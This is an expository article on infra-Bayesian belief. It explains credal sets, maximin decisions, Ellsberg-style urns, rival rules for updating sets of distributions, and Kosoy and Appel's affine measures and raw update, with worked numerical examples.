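# Affine measures and signed affine measures in infra-Bayesian belief

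## Beliefs as sets of probability distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) began to publish in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian theory, an agent's belief is a single probability distribution over outcomes. In infra-Bayesianism, it is a set, and the agent ranks its options by the lowest expected value that any member of the set gives them. Each member is an affine measure, which pairs a measure (a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor) with a constant that is never negative. A signed affine measure may also contain negative mass, as long as the constant is large enough to offset it. Kosoy and Appel added the scale and the constant because an agent has no good way to update a set of plain distributions on new evidence. Such sets were familiar in statistics, economics and philosophy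 long before 2020, and the mathematics of affine measures extends the mathematics developed for them.

### Distributions as rules for expected values

A payoff function, written f, is a continuous function that gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. Continuity matters only when there are infinitely many outcomes, such as endless sequences of coin tosses; with finitely many, every function is continuous. The limits 0 and 1 cost little, since shifting and rescaling bring any bounded payoff into that range. For a probability distribution μ over finitely many outcomes x, the expected value of f is the sum of probability times payoff:

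μ(f) = Σ μ(x) f(x)

If f pays 1 on heads and 0.2 on tails, its expected value under a fair coin is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Expected values also determine the probabilities. Suppose a rule assigns a nonnegative number to every payoff function, giving 0 to the function that always pays 0 and 1 to the function that always pays 1. Suppose it also respects mixtures, so that a half-and-half blend of two payoff functions gets the average of their values, and likewise for other proportions. Then the rule is the expected value under exactly one probability distribution. With finitely many outcomes, the probability of outcome x is the value of the bet that pays 1 on x and 0 on every other outcome. Every payoff function is a weighted sum of such bets, so their values determine all the others. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for his podcast AXRP, Kosoy described probability distributions as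 "just gadgets for taking expected values".

A finite measure m is a rule of the same kind, except that it may give the payoff 1 some value other than 1. That value is the measure's total mass. Take a measure that puts mass 0.3 on heads and 0.2 on tails. Its total mass is 0.5, and it gives the payoff function above 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34. The same number comes from the ordinary distribution with chances 0.6 and 0.4, which gives f the value 0.68, after multiplication by the scale 0.5. Every finite measure splits in this way into a scale and a probability distribution. (The constant in an affine measure relaxes the other condition, the one on the payoff 0.)

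### A coin of uncertain bias

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with some fixed chance between 0.4 and 0.7. A Bayesian has to weight the possible biases before betting; equal weights give heads a probability of 0.55. The agent could instead leave the biases unweighted, because nothing it knows favours equal weights over any others. Its uncertainty about the bias is then Knightian, which means that it assigns no probabilities to the possible values, not even ones it holds with little confidence. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about such uncertainty in 1921.

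A credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, represents this state of mind. The agent uses the whole set as its belief without settling on any one member. For the coin, the credal set B has one member for each chance of heads p from 0.4 to 0.7. It is closed because it contains its end points, and convex because it contains every weighted average of its members. The Knightian uncertainty is about which member is right, and ordinary probabilities apply within each member.

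E_B(f) denotes the worst-case expected value of f, which is its lowest expected value under any distribution in B. A bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails has expected value p, which is lowest at p = 0.4, so its worst-case expected value is 0.4. The opposite bet, on tails, has expected value 1 − p, which is lowest at p = 0.7, so its worst-case expected value is 0.3. The two minima come from different distributions in B, and no single distribution reproduces the agent's valuations, because the expected values of the two bets sum to 1 under any one distribution and these sum to 0.7.

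Isaac Levi argued in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) that a rational state of belief may be a convex set of probability functions. He also coined the term "credal set", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) based a theory of statistical inference on the lowest expected values, which he interpreted as prices. Under this interpretation, the agent with the coin would pay up to 0.4 for the bet on heads and would sell it for no less than 0.7, whereas orthodox theory requires a single fair price for buying and selling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, a scheme of buying prices comes from a set of distributions if and only if it meets three conditions: the price of a bet is at least its lowest payoff, the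 price of two bets together is at least the sum of their separate prices, and multiplying a bet by a positive number multiplies its price by the same number.

### The maximin rule

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value. If the true distribution is in B, the agent will get at least that much on average. Abraham Wald's 1950 criterion in statistics applies the same rule to losses by minimizing the largest expected loss. Here are four options for the coin.

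| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value across B | Worst-case expected value | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Half of each bet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sure payment of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Maximin over expected values is different from avoiding the worst outcome, because the minimum is taken over distributions, and each expected value is already an average over outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between the bet on heads and the sure payment of 0.1. An agent that avoids the worst outcome takes the payment, because the bet may pay nothing. A maximin agent takes the bet, because its expected value is 0.4 even under the least favourable distribution in the set. How cautious a maximin agent is therefore depends on how large its set is. If the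 set has one member, maximin is ordinary maximization of expected value. If the set contains every possible distribution, including those that assign probability 1 to a single outcome, E_B(f) is the smallest payoff, and the two policies agree.

Half of each bet does better than either bet alone, because the halves cancel each other's risk. The case for maximin rests largely on whether such hedging is reasonable. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) proves that an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when the agent ranks its options by their minimum expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Three of the axioms are standard. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, requires that an agent who is indifferent between two options like a blend of them at least as much as either. The fifth is a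 weaker form of the classical independence axiom, which requires that blending two options with the same third option never reverse the agent's preference between them. The weaker form requires this only when the third option is a sure payment.

The coin shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler could not require full independence, under which mixing two bets with the same third bet never changes which one the agent prefers. The agent values the bet on heads at 0.4 and the bet on tails at 0.3, so it prefers heads. If each is mixed half-and-half with a bet on heads, the first is still worth 0.4, but the second now pays 0.5 however the coin lands, so the agent prefers the second. A critic who finds this reversal irrational will keep full independence and, with it, a single distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that full independence ignores hedging, and that a person can picture a mixture with a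 sure payment more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary gamble.

They also had evidence about how people bet. In a thought experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's from 1961, one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People tend to be indifferent between black and red within each urn, but prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour they choose. No single distribution fits these preferences, because it would have to give black and red in the unknown urn probabilities below 0.5 each. A credal set can fit them. If the chance of black may be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet on the unknown urn has a worst-case value of 0.3. This evidence is weaker than it first looks, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than economists had assumed, and a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and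 Weinstein, who suggest that people suspect the odds are rigged. Neither point affects the theorem, which concerns what follows from the axioms.

Because bets can hedge each other, the agent has to apply the rule to whole plans rather than to one bet at a time. Adam Elga used this kind of case in a 2010 objection to imprecise beliefs. One bet loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, a second has the opposite payoffs, and the agent knows nothing about the coin's bias. Each bet alone has a worst-case expected value of −10, so an agent who judges them separately declines both and passes up a certain gain of 5. Elga argued that no decision rule for sets of distributions could forbid this, but later conceded in an erratum that some rules do. Maximin over complete plans forbids it, because the worst-case expected value is 5 for taking both bets, 0 for declining both, and −10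 for taking only one.

### Why weighted averages change nothing

An agent's set of probability distributions need not be convex. Suppose a coin came from one of two machines, one making coins with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other making coins with a 0.7 chance, and the agent has no probabilities for which machine made it. The agent's set then contains two distributions. Its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, also includes every weighted average of the two, so it covers every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.7. The closed convex hull of a set also includes the limits of sequences in its convex hull.

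Taking the closed convex hull of a set of probability distributions does not change the worst-case expected value of any payoff function f. Let v be the lowest expected value of f over the original set. A weighted average of two members, λμ + (1 − λ)ν, gives f the expected value λμ(f) + (1 − λ)ν(f), which is at least v because μ(f) and ν(f) are both at least v. Now suppose a sequence of distributions approaches a limit, in the sense that the expected value of every payoff function approaches its value at the limit. If every distribution in the sequence gives f an expected value of at least v, so does the limit. The added members therefore cannot lower the minimum, and they cannot raise it because the original members are still in the set.

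Philosophers have nevertheless disputed whether the averages belong in the set. If the coin is tossed twice, the tosses are independent whichever machine made it, and the chance of two heads is 0.16 or 0.49. The even average of these two distributions gives each toss a 0.55 chance of heads and gives two heads a chance of 0.325. Since 0.55 squared is 0.3025, the average treats the tosses as dependent, although both original distributions treat them as independent. This is awkward for Levi, who required convexity and read the members of the set as opinions between which the agent is undecided. Adding the average makes no difference to an agent who chooses by maximin, because it leaves the worst-case expected value of every payoff function unchanged, including those that depend on both tosses.

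This is as far as the simplification can go without losing information, because if two closed convex sets differ, some payoff function has different worst-case values under them, as Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in proving that their set of distributions is unique. Bets that pay 1 on some outcomes and 0 on the rest, whose worst-case values are the lowest probabilities of events, may not reveal the difference. For example, suppose one set contains the distributions over an urn's three colours in which red has probability between 0.2 and 0.4 and blue and yellow are equally likely. A larger set requires only that red's probability lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and that blue's and yellow's each lie between 0.3 and 0.4. Every such bet has the same worst-case value under both sets. But a payoff of 1 on blue, 0.5 on red and 0 on yellow has an expected value of exactly 0.5 under every distribution in the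 smaller set, and only 0.45 under one distribution in the larger set (red 0.3, blue 0.3, yellow 0.4).

### Environments too complex to represent

Kosoy and Appel came to credal sets through learning theory. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and its predictions come with guarantees when one of those descriptions is true. Often none can be, because the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner, or contains the learner itself, which is more complex than any hypothesis it can work with. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes this as the problem of an agent that "does not or cannot consider the true environment possible" when learning begins. Such an agent may still learn that its environment has some property. Kosoy's example, in the interview with Filan,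 is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others may be impossible to compute. Any single distribution the agent can use makes definite predictions about the other bits, and so does any average of such distributions. The credal set of all distributions that are certain of the zeros makes no such predictions. Under it, a bet of 1 on one of the regular zeros has a worst-case expected value of 1, and a bet on either value of any other bit has a worst-case expected value of 0. The agent can treat many such sets as rival hypotheses and assign them ordinary prior probabilities. If the real sequence fits one of the sets, the agent can learn that and benefit from it without having a true description of the whole sequence.

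## The trouble with updating such sets, 1989 to 2019

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms of 1989 apply to a single choice that an agent makes before it learns anything. Most agents choose repeatedly and learn things in between. A Bayesian agent handles this by conditioning. After observing an event E, it sets the probability of every outcome outside E to 0 and divides the remaining probabilities by the probability of E, so that they sum to 1 again. The obvious rule for a credal set is separate conditioning, in which the agent conditions each distribution in the set to get its new set. Economists also call this full Bayesian updating. However, an agent that follows this rule can end up acting against its own plans.

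### Why conditioning works for a single distribution

An agent is dynamically consistent if the choice that looks best to it after an observation is the one it would have planned beforehand. Bayesian agents have this property. Suppose that f and g are two plans that pay the same on every outcome outside E, and write μ(f | E) for the expected value of f after conditioning on E. The expected value of f splits into two parts:

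μ(f) = μ(E) × μ(f | E) + (expected payoff outside E)

The second part is the same for f and g. So if E has positive probability, f has the higher expected value before conditioning exactly when it has the higher expected value afterward. Once the agent has observed E, it can ignore what it would have received otherwise. Conversely, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) show in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that an agent that maximizes expected value and updates to a new probability distribution is dynamically consistent only if it uses Bayes' rule. They regard this as the main justification for the rule.

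With a credal set B, the agent takes the minimum of the whole right-hand side over μ in B. The probability of E, the conditional value and the payoff outside E all depend on μ, and the minimum of a sum is generally not the sum of the minima. The distribution that is worst for the whole plan may therefore not be the worst for the part of the plan inside E.

### An urn with three colours

In one of Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Every distribution in the agent's credal set gives red a chance of 1/3, black a chance of q and yellow a chance of 2/3 − q, where q can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The agent can bet on red or on black, and a winning bet pays 1. The payoff on yellow is the same for both bets, and the agent knows in advance whether it is 0 or 1.

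| Payoff on yellow | Bet | Expected value | Worst case before the draw | Worst case after "not yellow", by separate conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | Black | q | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Red | 1 − q | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | Black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

If yellow pays 0, a maximin agent bets on red, which has a worst-case expected payoff of 1/3, against 0 for black. If yellow pays 1, the agent bets on black, which has a worst-case expected payoff of 2/3, against 1/3 for red, because all 60 black and yellow balls win whatever their proportion. Most people's preferences follow this pattern.

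Now suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it bets. Its choice between red and black matters only if the ball is not yellow. It should therefore still plan to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1.

Conditioning each distribution separately makes the agent abandon its plan to bet on black. Given that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + q), where q is the prior probability of black. This is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has 60. The worst-case expected value is now 1/3 for the bet on red and 0 for the bet on black, so the agent bets on red whatever yellow would have paid. If yellow pays 1, this strategy has a worst-case expected value of 1/3 at the outset, while betting on black without listening has 2/3. The agent would therefore give up any amount less than 1/3 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow, which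 a Bayesian never has a reason to do.

If the agent may split its stake, separate conditioning also makes it abandon a plan to bet on red. Half a bet on red and half on black pays 0.5 if either colour is drawn. If yellow pays 0, this split bet is worth 1/6 beforehand, against 1/3 for red. After "not yellow", the split bet is worth 0.5 for certain, while red is still worth only 1/3.

Separate conditioning goes wrong because it discards the payoff on yellow and how well each distribution predicted the observation. Under the distribution with no black balls, the bet on black is worthless after "not yellow". But that distribution also gives yellow a chance of 2/3, so when yellow paid 1, the plan to bet on black still had an expected payoff of 2/3. The same distribution gave "not yellow" a chance of 1/3, while the one with 60 black balls made it certain, yet separate conditioning treats the two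 equally afterwards.

The second loss is serious for an agent that has to learn. For the coin whose chance of heads is fixed somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, the distribution with a chance of 0.4 treats the tosses as independent, so conditioning it on any record of tosses leaves the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.4. An agent that uses separate conditioning will still value a bet on heads at 0.4 after a thousand tosses of which 700 were heads.

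### Why the payoff on yellow cannot be dropped

No other way of conditioning the set would help, as long as the result does not depend on the payoff on yellow. After "not yellow", the bet on red pays 1 on red and 0 on black, and the bet on black pays the reverse, whether yellow would have paid 0 or 1. An agent whose new belief depends only on its old set and the observation therefore faces the same bets with the same belief in both cases, so it must have the same preference between them. But it planned to bet on red in one case and on black in the other. The argument does not depend on maximin. It applies to any theory under which Ellsberg's pattern of bets is reasonable and what might have happened stops mattering once it has not happened. Decision theorists call the second condition consequentialism.

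If the agent's updated set contained only the distribution that gives red and black a chance of 1/2 each, the agent would be indifferent between the two bets and could follow either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this solution by adding a third option, and the same method works here. Let the third option be a hedge that pays 0.6 on red and on black, and pays the same on yellow as the other bets do. Beforehand the hedge is worth 0.2 if yellow pays 0 and 0.6 if yellow pays 1, which is less than the planned bet in both cases. After "not yellow" it pays 0.6 for certain. To stay with red, the agent must then give red a chance of at least 0.6 under every distribution in its updated set, and to stay with black it must do the same for black, so no single set allows the agent to follow both plans.

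None of these problems arises for someone who rejects Ellsberg's pattern and keeps to a single distribution, but everyone else has to give something up.

### Restricting the sets

One response is to allow only those credal sets for which separate conditioning works. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, proved that maximin preferences at successive times are dynamically consistent exactly when the agent conditions each distribution separately and its original set is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's chances for the next observation with the conditional chances that any members, possibly different ones for different observations, give to what follows.

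The urn's set is not rectangular. Let s be the chance that the ball is not yellow, and r the chance that it is red given that it is not yellow. Both range from 1/3 to 1, but s × r is always 1/3 because the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add every other pair of values in the two ranges. One such pair combines s = 1, from the urn with 60 black balls, with r = 1, from the urn with no black balls, and it makes the ball certain to be red.

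In the enlarged set, the bet on red when yellow pays 1 has expected value 1 − s(1 − r), which has a minimum of 1/3, at s = 1 and r = 1/3. The bet on black when yellow pays 1 has expected value 1 − s × r, which has a minimum of 0, at s = 1 and r = 1. The agent therefore now prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow. Its plans agree with its later choices, but only because it has abandoned the Ellsberg choice that caused the difficulty. The same reversal occurs in Epstein and Schneider's less extreme version, where the number of black balls varies only from 15 to 45. There the original set favours black-or-yellow by 2/3 to 1/2, and the enlarged set favours red-or-yellow by 1/2 to 4/9.

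They take this to show that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic". They also distinguish the probability laws that an agent thinks possible from the set of laws it uses to make decisions, which already incorporates reasoning backwards from later choices to earlier ones. On this reading, the agent can decide as if all the balls might be red without believing that they might be. This distinction does not help an agent that wanted to bet on black-or-yellow because it had counted the red balls.

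Rectangular sets are more natural when the agent is uncertain about each step of a process. Epstein and Schneider describe a quantity that rises or falls by 1 at each step, where the chance of a rise lies within a fixed interval around 1/2 and may differ from step to step. The set of all such processes is rectangular by construction. Such models are common in finance and macroeconomics, where Epstein and Schneider accept the case for dynamic consistency without qualification. The coin with a fixed unknown bias doesn't fit this approach, because its chance of heads must be the same on every toss and a rectangular set would have to include coins whose bias changes.

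Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will be told. The urn's original set is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red, because every member gives red the same chance, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. An agent that relies on rectangular sets therefore has to know in advance which questions it will learn the answers to, and in what order. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) arrives at a similar condition for a theory that replaces the minimum in maximin with a smoother aversion to uncertainty.

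### Fixing a payoff for what did not happen

Gilboa and Schmeidler returned to the problem in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (working paper 1991, journal article 1993). They kept the original set and changed how the agent derives its later preferences from it. The agent chooses a payoff function h for outcomes outside E. After observing E, it prefers f to g if, beforehand, it would have preferred a plan that gives f on E and h elsewhere to one that gives g on E and h elsewhere.

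For the urn, h is a payoff on yellow. After "not yellow", the agent bets on red if it has set h to 0 and on black if it has set h to 1. It follows its plan whenever h matches what yellow would have paid. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses one h for all decisions, so the agent abandons one of the two plans whichever value it fixes.

They argued for setting h to the best possible prize. The agent then treats the observation as a disappointment, as though the best outcome would have followed had E not occurred, which suits the pessimism of maximin. For a broad class of credal sets, including the urn's, this choice of h is equivalent to the maximum-likelihood rule, under which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave E the highest probability and conditions them on E. In the urn, only the distribution with 60 black balls made "not yellow" certain. After one observation, the agent is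 left with a single distribution that gives red a chance of 1/3 and black a chance of 2/3, and it bets on black even if yellow would have paid 0.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defends conditioning each distribution separately against this rule. She argues that a cautious agent should reject a distribution only if it is sure that the distribution is false, but concedes that keeping distributions that made the observation very improbable may seem extreme. Her main axiom requires that if an agent is indifferent between a gamble f and a sure payment y after observing E, it is also indifferent beforehand between y and the plan that pays f on E and y elsewhere. She proves that, if every distribution in the set gives E a positive probability, maximin preferences satisfy this axiom exactly when the agent conditions each distribution separately.

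In the urn example, the axiom holds for both bets. After "not yellow", the bet on red is worth 1/3. Beforehand, a plan that pays 1 on red, 0 on black and 1/3 on yellow has an expected value of 5/9 − q/3, whose minimum over the set is also 1/3. For the bet on black, both values are 0 when yellow pays 0. So separate conditioning preserves the agent's valuation of each bet when yellow pays what that bet will be worth after the update. However, the agent has to compare the two bets when yellow pays the same under both, and separate conditioning does not preserve that comparison.

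*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes a compromise between the two rules. The agent sets a threshold that may depend on the event, discards the distributions that gave the observation too low a probability, and conditions the rest. A threshold of 0 gives separate conditioning, and the highest possible threshold gives the maximum-likelihood rule. In the urn, a threshold of 1/2 removes every distribution with q below 1/6, and the bets on red and black are then tied at 1/3. An agent with a lower threshold bets on red and one with a higher threshold bets on black, whatever yellow pays, so changing the threshold only changes which plan the agent breaks.

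### Letting the belief depend on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff kept both the Ellsberg choices and dynamic consistency by letting the agent's new belief depend on more than its old belief and the observation. Under their rules, the new belief also depends on the plan the agent chose and the options it had. The agent keeps enough of the distributions that support the plan for the plan to remain best, and discards those that would undermine it.

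Suppose the agent can bet on red, on black, or on a mixture of the two. If yellow pays 0, the agent planned to bet on red, and it keeps the distributions under which red is at least as likely as black. After "not yellow", these give red a chance between 1/2 and 1, so red is worth 1/2 in the worst case and black 0. If yellow pays 1, the agent planned to bet on black, and it keeps the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. These give black a chance between 1/2 and 2/3, so black is worth 1/2 in the worst case and red 1/3. In both cases, the agent follows its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that an update rule with this property exists for every credal set and every event to which all its members give positive probability, and they identify the one that discards as little of the set as possible.

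The drawback is that the updated set no longer describes only what the agent knows about the urn. Two agents who start with the same set and make the same observation can end up with different beliefs because one was promised a payment on yellow and the other was not. An agent offered an unexpected new bet after the observation has to evaluate it with a set tailored to another decision. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this, following Mark Machina's 1989 argument that when agents' preferences do not separate across events, the risks they have already borne can properly affect what they choose next. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extended the approach beyond maximin, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) supplied algorithms for it.

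Hanany and Klibanoff deliberately require only that the chosen plan remain best after updating. A stronger standard would have the agent preserve its whole ranking of the available plans that pay the same outside E. They prove that no rule that produces a set of probability distributions can meet this standard, even if the rule may depend on the plan.

The reason is visible in the urn when yellow pays 0.5. A plan that pays 0 on red and 1 on black is worth 1/3 beforehand, and so is one that pays 0 on red and 0.5 on black. To remain indifferent between them after "not yellow", the agent must have a distribution in its updated set that gives black no chance. A plan that pays 0 on red and 0.4 on black and one that pays 0.2 on red and 0.3 on black are also worth the same beforehand, 4/15. But with such a distribution in the updated set, the first is worth 0 and the second 0.2, so the agent is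 no longer indifferent between them.

Before the update, the agent's worst case has few black balls when black pays more than yellow, and many when black pays less. The switch happens where black pays the same as yellow, here 0.5. A set of distributions over red and black cannot represent this threshold, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number multiplies every worst-case value by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. To preserve its whole ranking, the agent would have to keep track of something besides distributions.

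### Planning around a change of mind

An agent can also accept that its preferences will change, predict what it will choose after each observation, and select the best plan that it will actually carry out. Marciano Siniscalchi developed this approach, known as consistent planning, for agents averse to uncertainty. Epstein and Schneider had pointed out that a theory without dynamic consistency needs an account of how an agent resolves conflicts between its earlier and later preferences.

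If yellow pays 1, a consistent planner with the urn's set and separate conditioning knows that it will bet on red after "not yellow", so it values its situation at 1/3. It would pay 0.2 to commit to black, because that leaves it with 2/3 − 0.2, or about 0.47. It correctly predicts its own choices, but it will still pay to restrict its options or avoid information. Without a means of commitment it bets on red, so Hanany and Klibanoff count the model in Siniscalchi's 2006 paper among those that cannot produce the Ellsberg choices in the urn with an announcement.

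The economists did not settle on one of these answers. Hill (2020) argued that the standard treatments had stated dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that stating it better removes its conflict with preferences like those in Ellsberg's urn example.

### Kosoy's incomplete models

Kosoy arrived at the same difficulty from learning theory. In 2017 she published a forecasting method that uses incomplete models, her term for convex sets of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. The forecaster starts with a list of these models. If the process that generates the data belongs to one of them, the forecasts converge to that model. For instance, if every second bit of a sequence is 0, the forecaster learns to predict those zeros.

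A forecaster makes one prediction at a time, but an agent that acts on incomplete models has to carry out a plan, and each observation may lead it to depart from that plan. Kosoy and Appel say they found no good update rule for these models until 2020, when they attached a scale factor and a constant to each distribution.

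## 2020: a scale and a constant for each distribution

Appel and Kosoy, posting as Diffractor and Vanessa, explained these additions in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* in August 2020. Appel had meant only to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models into one account, but the mathematics in those posts did not work out in detail. After five months the two had a more general theory, with almost all the ideas and theorems coming from Kosoy. They divide every update into a raw update, which removes whatever the observation has ruled out, and a second step, which rescales what remains. The scale and the constant both come from the raw update.

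### The scale

Suppose an agent's set contains two distributions, and the agent makes an observation to which one gave a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.01. Conditioning each distribution separately divides by these probabilities and so discards the difference between them. Kosoy and Appel leave out the division. They only remove the outcomes that are now impossible, which turns the two distributions into measures with total masses of 0.5 and 0.01. Each measure has the form λμ, where μ is the distribution that separate conditioning would have produced, and the scale λ is the probability that the original distribution gave to the observation.

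A Bayesian with a single distribution can ignore the scale, because it multiplies the value of every option by the same number. In a set of distributions, each has its own scale, so the scales affect which distribution gives the minimum value.

On its own, though, the scale makes a maximin agent behave worse. A measure with total mass 0.01 gives every payoff function a value of at most 0.01, so it will supply the minimum for almost every option. The agent will then choose as if the distribution that predicted the observation worst were true. Before the observation, that distribution was less likely to supply the minimum, because it gave probability 0.99 to other observations, and its expected payoff included what the agent would have earned after those.

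The calculation has to include those earnings. Suppose the agent's plan earns 0.6 on average after any other observation, under both distributions. The other observations then contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the plan's expected value under the distribution that predicted well, and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under the one that predicted badly. If the agent's next choice has expected payoffs x and y under the two distributions after conditioning, the totals are 0.3 + 0.5x and 0.594 + 0.01y. The first total is lower whenever x is below 0.588, so the distribution that predicted well now usually determines the choice.

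### A coin and two environments

Kosoy and Appel motivate the constant with an example in which the scales are equal and so cannot matter. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it gets 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has four possible plans and Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

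| Word if the coin lands heads | Word if the coin lands tails | Expected payoff in COPY | Expected payoff in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Always saying "tails" is the best plan, with a worst-case expected value of 0.5, against 0.25 for matching the coin.

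Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 0.5, so both keep a scale of 0.5. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Both words have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, although it strongly preferred one of the two plans before the flip.

Indifference may look like a mild failure, since the agent could still break the tie in favour of its plan. It becomes an outright conflict if the agent can randomize. Suppose the agent says "tails" on tails, and on heads says "heads" with probability p. Before the toss, this plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5p in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5p in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is highest, at 0.625, when p is 0.25. After heads, the two environments are worth 0.5p and 0.5 − 0.5p, and the agent prefers p = 0.5. That choice lowers the value of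 the whole plan to 0.5. (Kosoy and Appel themselves allow only deterministic plans, partly because an agent cannot assume that it has a source of random numbers that its environment is unable to read.)

The remedy is to add an off-history value to each environment's value. This is what the agent would have earned there had the coin landed tails, multiplied by the probability of tails. For an agent that would have said "tails" on tails, it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. These worst cases are the values the agent gave the two plans before the toss. With the same correction, the best randomized choice is p = 0.25.

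The answer changes if the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails. Its off-history value is then 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent should now say "heads". The two agents have the same uncertainty, observation and payoffs after heads, but they should say different words because they would have acted differently on tails.

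### Affine measures and the raw update

An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (m, b) of a nonnegative finite measure m and a constant b of at least 0. It gives a payoff function f the value m(f) + b. The name comes from the term for a linear function plus a constant. In Filan's interview, Kosoy explained the scale as a record of how probable the agent's present branch was at the outset, and the constant as a record of expected utility in the counterfactual branches. A probability distribution μ is the a-measure (μ, 0), so a credal set is a set of a-measures whose scales are all 1 and whose constants are all 0. The worst-case expected value of f over a set B of a-measures is

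E_B(f) = the lowest value of m(f) + b for any (m, b) in B

The coin example fits this definition if the environment counts as part of the outcome. This gives four outcomes, and the agent's plan determines the payoff on each. One distribution splits its probability evenly between COPY with heads and COPY with tails, and the other does the same for REVERSE HEADS. After heads, an agent that would have said "tails" on tails has two a-measures. One has mass 0.5 on COPY with heads and a constant of 0.5, and the other has mass 0.5 on REVERSE HEADS with heads and a constant of 0.25. Weighted averages of the two are also in the convex set, but they do not change any minimum.

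To perform a raw update on an event E, the agent needs its old set B and a payoff function g that gives its payoffs outside E under its plan. Each member (m, b) changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m cut down to E, b + Σ m(x) g(x) over the outcomes x outside E)

The measure loses all its mass outside E, and the constant grows by what that mass was worth. If the agent then evaluates a payoff function f on E, the updated member gives it

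(sum of m(x) f(x) inside E) + (sum of m(x) g(x) outside E) + b

This is the value that the old member gave to the payoff function that equals f on E and g everywhere else. The equality holds for every member, so it holds for the minimum. Writing B′ for the updated set,

E_B′(f) = E_B(f on E, g off E)

This line proves dynamic consistency. If one of two options looks better after the observation, it also looked better beforehand as a way of completing the same plan. With infinitely many outcomes, the combined payoff function must also be continuous. It always is when E consists of all infinite sequences that begin with a given finite history, at least if each step has finitely many possibilities. This is the case for an agent that learns one thing at a time.

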